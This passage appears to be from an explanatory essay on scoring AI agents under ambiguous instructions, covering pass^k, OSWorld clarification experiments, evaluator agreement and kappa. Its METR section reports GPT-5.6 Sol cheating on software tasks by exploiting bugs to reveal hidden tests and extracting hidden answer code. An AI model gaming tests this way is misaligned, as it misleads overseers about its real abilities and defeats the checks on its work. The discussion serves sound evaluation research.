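The annotators' agreement doesn't rule this out. They judged whether the core task was the same, which is a looser standard than having the same target set. They also saw the two versions together, and someone who has just read about a counter may not notice that the short version leaves it out. A stricter check would show each person only one version and ask which of several possible outcomes satisfy the instruction. The pair would count as a rewording if both groups accepted the same outcomes. Even then, the judge would have to decide whose interpretations to use before running a rewording test.

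These problems probably don't explain the whole decline. GPT-4o returned an empty plan for 10.3% of the original instructions and 18.9% of the short ones, and an empty plan fails under almost any reading. This 8.6-point rise is nearly as large as GPT-4o's fall in success, although GPT-4o may have failed some of those tasks anyway. Success also fell by 15 points for rewordings that most people would expect to have the same result, such as shortening "pick up the knife, cut the bread" to "cut the bread".

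### Repeated runs and pass^k

An agent may also give different results when nothing has changed. *Pass^k* estimates the probability that $k$ runs of the same task all succeed. If an agent runs each of $N$ tasks $n$ times and succeeds $c_x$ times on task $x$, then

$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_x \frac{\binom{c_x}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The fraction is the share of possible groups of $k$ runs in which every run succeeded. Suppose an agent attempts three tasks four times each and succeeds four times on the first, three times on the second and once on the third. Four runs form six possible pairs. All six pairs succeed on the first task, three on the second and none on the third, so pass^2 is $(1 + 0.5 + 0)/3 = 0.5$. The ordinary success rate is 8 out of 12, or 0.67.

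Pass^k also depends on how the instruction is read. Suppose an agent told to archive the last three reports picks the three newest in half its runs and the three lowest in the list in the other half, and that these are different files. Under either reading, it succeeds in half its runs and has a one-in-eight chance of succeeding three times in a row, even though every run did something defensible. An agent with a fixed habit can have a perfect pass^k if the habit matches the instruction, because repeating a run doesn't test whether the agent would act differently if the instruction changed.

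### Clearer instructions on OSWorld

In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) studied why agents succeed at a task once and fail the next time. They used OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop software tasks. In one experiment, they rewrote the instructions to make the success criteria explicit. In another, they kept the original instructions but changed the desktop's wallpaper, cursor size, dock position, icons and time zone. The table gives their results as pass^3, the share of tasks on which all three runs succeeded.

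| Model | Original | Clarified instructions | Changed desktop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.454 | 0.576 | 0.416 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.612 | 0.673 | 0.557 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.357 | 0.382 | 0.355 |

For GPT-5, clarification had about three times as large an effect as changing the desktop, and the loss on the changed desktop could be due to chance. For Claude, the two effects were nearly the same size, a gain of 0.061 from clarification and a loss of 0.055 on the changed desktop. Kimi's pass^3 hardly changed in either experiment. Its small gain from clarification could be due to chance, although its total number of successful runs rose significantly.

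Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues describe the desktop changes as purely cosmetic. That is clearly true of the wallpaper, but switching the time zone from Los Angeles to Tokyo could change which date "tomorrow" refers to. A judge should check that no task depends on the time zone before treating the changes as a state test with a fixed target.

They conclude from the other experiment that ambiguous instructions make agents less reliable. This is plausible, and their examples are truly ambiguous. Told to "Make Times New Roman the default Font", GPT-5 changed the default for the open document, but the checker required changing it for the whole program. Asked to add a note to a slide, Kimi added a comment, but the checker required speaker notes. Both agents succeeded after a simulated user clarified the instruction.

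But the clarified instructions may have done more than choose between readings. GPT-5 wrote them after seeing the evaluation script, and was told to add anything the script checked that the original instructions hadn't made clear. AM-Bench removed requirements from instructions but still scored against those requirements, and this experiment did roughly the reverse.

One original instruction asked the agent to add the researcher Yann LeCun to a spreadsheet using Google Scholar. The new version gave the address of his profile page, the location of the file and the exact columns to fill in, and success rose from 0% to 100%. Naming the columns may make clear what the user wanted, but giving the address also means the agent doesn't have to search for the page. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues acknowledge that the new version avoided search errors and login problems.

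Another clarification changed the task. The user had asked for the addresses of five self-service machines, but a faulty checker accepted only three items, so the clarified instruction asked for three. The agents then succeeded in all three runs, up from none in three. An agent that found five correct addresses would have followed the original instruction and failed the new one. The clarification was in effect a meaning test, because it changed the target set. The improvement shows that the agents could satisfy the checker when told what it accepted, but it does not show that "five" was ambiguous.

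The researchers reviewed the clarifications by using runs by GPT-5 and Claude to find large changes in success, then corrected 25 of the 361 instructions by hand. Twenty had made the task impossible and five had made it too easy, one of them by giving the agent the web address it was supposed to find. But the researchers mainly checked whether a clarification helped agents satisfy the evaluation script, so they could have approved one that departed from what the user had asked for.

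In a separate experiment, agents could retry failed tasks up to five times. When they were told only that they had failed, Kimi's pass^3 rose from 0.357 to 0.496, a much larger gain than it had made from clarified instructions. When a simulated user also explained what was wrong, Kimi's pass^3 rose to 0.634. Some of the improvement therefore came from extra attempts and from knowing that the previous one had failed, though an agent could also use that knowledge to try another reading. The explanations sometimes went beyond what the user meant. When an instruction asked Claude to turn off "Dim screen when inactive", it turned off dimming, but the checker tested a different setting. The simulated user told Claude that setting's name and the value it should have.

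These experiments show that agents succeed more consistently when the instruction states what the checker requires. To find out how much of the gain comes from resolving ambiguity, researchers could ask people who haven't seen the evaluation script to sort the added details by whether they clarify which plausible reading is meant, save the agent work or change the task. The researchers could then add each kind separately and rerun the agents.

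## Scoring the same runs under each reading

If two readings of an instruction are still defensible after the runs finish, the judge can score every run under each reading and see how much the choice changes the results.

The numbers in this example are invented. A tester gives an agent the instruction "Move the last three reports into the archive folder" 20 times, with the files arranged differently each time. Under reading A, a run succeeds if the three reports with the latest creation dates are in the archive and everything else is where it was. Reading B is the same except that the three reports must be the ones that were lowest in the list when the run began.

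| The outcome satisfies | Runs |
|---|---|
| Only A | 9 |
| Only B | 4 |
| Both | 5 |
| Neither | 2 |

### Four scores from 20 runs

The runs that satisfy both readings count towards each score, so the success rates are

$$C_A = \frac{9+5}{20} = 70\%, \qquad C_B = \frac{4+5}{20} = 45\%.$$

If the judge accepts either reading, 18 runs pass and the score is 90%. If the judge requires both, only 5 pass and the score is 25%.

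Accepting either reading gives a score 20 points higher than the better of the two single readings. The difference comes from the four runs in which the agent archived the lowest three reports and these weren't the newest. The agent reached an acceptable outcome in 18 runs, but it didn't use the same target in all of them. A user who always means "newest" would get the wrong reports in six out of 20 runs, even though four of those mistakes were defensible.

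The agent may still have followed a consistent rule that neither reading describes. For instance, if the date column was hidden in all four runs that satisfy only B, the agent may be using dates when it can see them and position when it can't. Some people would defend that rule as a third reading, but a judge who found it by looking at the results would have to test it on new folders.

The 25% score depends mostly on the folders. Neither reading allows the agent to move any other files, so an outcome can satisfy both only if the three newest reports are also the lowest three. We can tell that they weren't in 13 of the folders because the outcome satisfied only one reading. Even a perfect agent could therefore have satisfied both readings in at most seven of the 20 runs, or 35%. If the readings had allowed extra files in the archive, an agent could have satisfied both every time by archiving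 the whole folder.

### Runs that can't separate the readings

In the five runs that satisfy both readings, the judge can't tell which one the agent followed. Imagine two agents, one that always goes for the newest reports and one that always goes for the lowest, and suppose that each archives the files it is after 90% of the time. If the two readings pick out the same three files, both agents have a 90% chance of archiving them. The evidence that a success provides for one agent over the other is the ratio of these chances:

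$$\frac{P(\text{success} \mid \text{goes for newest})}{P(\text{success} \mid \text{goes for lowest})} = \frac{0.9}{0.9} = 1.$$

A ratio of 1 leaves the judge's opinion unchanged, and so would a thousand more runs like this one. In a folder where the two readings pick out different reports, the agent that targets the lowest reports might archive the newest three only 2% of the time, by mistake. Seeing the newest three in the archive would then favor the other agent by 45 to 1.

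The five runs show that the agent can find the archive and move files into it, but they also raise the scores under both readings. If the tester had sorted all 20 folders from oldest to newest, the agent might have scored 90% under both A and B, and nobody would have noticed that "last" was ambiguous.

Only the 13 other successful runs give evidence of the agent's preference, and they split nine to four in favor of A. This is weak evidence, because an agent that chose between the readings by coin toss would produce a split at least this uneven, in either direction, about 27% of the time. The judge could run two further tests, though neither would show which reading the user meant. Using more folders where the two readings give different results would test whether the agent has a real preference. Running the same folder several times, as for pass^k, would show whether its choice varies at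 random.

### Two evaluators who make no mistakes

Now suppose that two evaluators score the 20 runs. One holds reading A, the other holds reading B, and neither ever makes a mistake.

| | B's evaluator passes | B's evaluator fails |
|---|---|---|
| A's evaluator passes | 5 | 9 |
| A's evaluator fails | 4 | 2 |

They agree on the five runs they both pass and the two they both fail, which is 35% of the total. Evaluators can also agree by chance, especially if both pass nearly everything, so researchers often report *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for this. It compares the raw agreement $p_o$ with $p_e$, the agreement we would expect if each evaluator kept the same overall pass rate but gave verdicts that had nothing to do with the other's. Here the pass rates are 70% and 45%, so

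$$p_e = 0.70 \times 0.45 + 0.30 \times 0.55 = 0.48,$$

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.35 - 0.48}{1 - 0.48} = -0.25.$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, so these two evaluators agree less often than chance would predict. They disagree so often because, in most of these folders, an outcome that satisfies one reading must fail the other.

Every verdict is correct under the reading held by the evaluator who gave it, so retraining would raise kappa only if it changed somebody's reading. Someone who saw only the kappa of −0.25 would probably conclude that the evaluators were careless or badly trained, and might replace them.

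Kappa also depends on the choice of folders. If the target files had been the same under both readings in all 20 folders and the agent had succeeded in 18, the same two evaluators would have agreed every time and kappa would have been 1. Kappa can also be low despite high agreement when nearly all the runs pass. If each evaluator fails a different run out of 20, they agree on 90% of the runs, but chance agreement is 90.5%, so kappa is about −0.05. The four counts are therefore worth publishing along with kappa. Fleiss's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha are the usual statistics for more than two evaluators, and both need the same caution.

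High agreement can be just as misleading. Two evaluators who both apply reading A without error will have a kappa of 1, but if the user meant B, 13 of their 20 verdicts are wrong. The success rate reflects only part of this error. Nine false passes and four false fails partly cancel out, so the reported 70% is only 25 points too high.

### One verdict per run

Readings A and B conflict on 13 of the 20 runs, so $D$ is 65%. By the limit derived earlier, any single set of verdicts must have an error rate of at least $D/2$, or 32.5%, under at least one reading. Since 32.5% of 20 runs is 6.5, at least seven verdicts must be wrong under that reading. The results for the four scoring rules are as follows.

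| Rule | Score | Wrong verdicts if A is right | Wrong verdicts if B is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score by A | 70% | 0 | 13 |
| Score by B | 45% | 13 | 0 |
| Accept either | 90% | 4 | 9 |
| Require both | 25% | 9 | 4 |

The errors in each row add up to 13. Accepting either reading gives nine wrong verdicts if the user meant B, while splitting the disputed runs as evenly as possible gives at most seven, whichever reading the user meant.

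Dropping the disputed runs doesn't help much either. It leaves five successes out of seven, or 71%, which happens to be close to the score under A. But it removes every successful run in which the choice of reading mattered.

Large benchmarks often spread the runs among many evaluators, whose readings then get mixed together. Suppose each run goes to one evaluator picked at random from a pool in which 60% hold reading A and 40% hold reading B. The expected pass rate is

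$$0.6 \times 70\% + 0.4 \times 45\% = 60\%.$$

The expected pass rate of 60% matches the share of evaluators who hold A only by coincidence. The agent's success rate is not 60% under either reading. If 80% of next year's evaluators hold A, the expected pass rate rises to 65%, and the agent will seem to have improved by five points without changing.

Taking a majority vote among three evaluators hardly helps if they are picked afresh for each run. The majority will hold A in about 65% of runs, so the expected pass rate is about 61%. Using the same panel for every run would at least give either 70% or 45%, each of which is the score under a single reading.

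The pool's verdicts are more useful if the benchmark publishes them for each run. With enough evaluators per run, about 100% would pass the five runs that satisfy both readings, 60% would pass the nine that satisfy only A, 40% would pass the four that satisfy only B, and none would pass the other two. Pass rates clustered around 60% and 40% suggest that the evaluators are divided between two readings. Careless mistakes would be more likely to produce a few dissenting verdicts on each of many runs.

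### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, ran it on METR's suite of software tasks (METR, June 2026). The same set of runs produced three very different results, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated.

The results are *time horizons*, a measure introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). An agent's 50% horizon is the length of task at which it should succeed half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. It is not how long the agent itself can keep running, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out.

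According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, the method is to run a model about eight times on each task and then fit a logistic curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time. We can write such a curve as

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\!\big[-\beta\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\big]},$$

where $t$ is the time the task takes a person, $h$ is the model's horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If $t$ equals $h$, the predicted chance of success is one half. The horizon therefore depends on which runs METR labels as successes.

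METR counts a model as cheating when it improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using "strategies disallowed by the task", rather than solving the task within the expected constraints. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol included exploits in some of its intermediate submissions that revealed information about a task's hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

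| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement of what the model can do. It instead used other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that the model wasn't far beyond the state of the art.

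The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. A made-up example with two task lengths shows how relabelling can have such a large effect. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks and 40% of 16-hour tasks. The curve through these two points crosses 50% at about 8.5 hours. If the tester relabels enough failures to raise success on the 16-hour tasks to 60%, the curve crosses 50% at about 50 hours. The longest tasks in this example take 16 hours, so the 50-hour figure is an extrapolation. METR had a similar problem because only five of its 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

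The ratio of 24 also doesn't mean that the model is 24 times as capable under one rule as under another. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely rose across tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes but rose nearly in a straight line elsewhere, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Even if everyone agreed about which runs had succeeded, the horizon would depend partly on which curve was fitted.

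Discarding the cheating runs avoids deciding whether they succeeded, but it left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours. The remaining runs are also unlikely to be a fair sample if the model cheats more on some kinds of task than on others.

### Ambiguous wording or disputed constraints

Readings A and B came from a word that people can take in two ways. METR's scoring rules differ over whether the way the model got its result matters. One rule accepts any submission that gets a passing score, and the other also requires the model to have stayed within the constraints. In the notation used earlier,

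$$T_{\text{within constraints}} \subset T_{\text{any passing score}}.$$

Every run that passes METR's strict rule also passes its loose one, so choosing the wrong rule produces errors in only one direction. A judge who wrongly uses the loose rule makes only false passes, and one who wrongly uses the strict rule makes only false fails. With A and B, choosing the wrong reading produces errors in both directions, and some of them cancel out.

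The case is therefore more about which constraints belong to the target than about ambiguous wording. If a task explicitly disallows a strategy, a run that uses it fails under any sensible reading of the instruction. Exploiting a bug that the task doesn't mention is less clear-cut. A user could say "Solve this, and feel free to read the hidden tests" without contradicting herself, so by the cancellation test the ban on reading them comes from the context, not the words. Most people who set a programming test would still expect a candidate to know about the ban. METR didn't present the loose rule as another fair reading of its tasks. Its standard method counts these runs as failures, and the other two figures show how much the results depend on that choice.

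METR believes that the exact phrasing of task instructions, like the prompts in the software around the model, can influence how often a model cheats. That wouldn't make the original phrasing ambiguous, since people also break fewer rules when someone has just reminded them to follow them. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that OpenAI partly blamed the model's overreach on "interpreting user instructions too permissively". But OpenAI was explaining the model's behavior on its employees' coding tasks, so this doesn't show that the model misunderstood METR's task instructions.

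A tester could check for misunderstanding by asking the model beforehand whether it may read the hidden tests, and by adding an explicit ban on reading them to half the runs. If the model answers yes, and reads the tests only in runs without the ban, it probably interpreted the original instruction as allowing this.

The strict rule is a fairly good way to estimate how long a task the model can be expected to complete within the constraints. It is a weaker measure of ability, because a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. The strict score can also include false passes, because a run with an exploit that METR didn't notice counts as a success under all three rules.

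### A reporting template

Six pieces of information are enough for a reader to understand most of what matters about such a result. METR's post gives the score under each rule but not how many runs METR flagged as cheating, so a reader can't tell whether the gap between 11.3 and 270 hours comes from a few runs or a large share of them.

The version below is filled in for the invented example, where the user said before the runs that by "last" she meant newest. The main result is therefore 70%, and the score under B shows how much the result depends on her answer. Agreement appears twice because evaluators using different readings may disagree even if neither has made a mistake.

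| Item | Entry for the example |
|---|---|
| Instruction | "Move the last three reports into the archive folder", given once in each of 20 differently arranged folders |
| Readings considered | A: the three reports with the latest creation dates, and nothing else moved. B: the three reports lowest in the list at the start, and nothing else moved |
| Chosen interpreter | The user, who chose A before the runs |
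| Score under each reading | A: 14 of 20 (70%). B: 9 of 20 (45%). Either: 18 of 20 (90%). Both: 5 of 20 (25%) |
| Share of runs that separate the readings | 13 of 20 (65%): 9 satisfy only A and 4 satisfy only B |
| Evaluators' agreement | Same reading: 100%. Different readings: 35%, with 48% expected by chance and a kappa of −0.25 |
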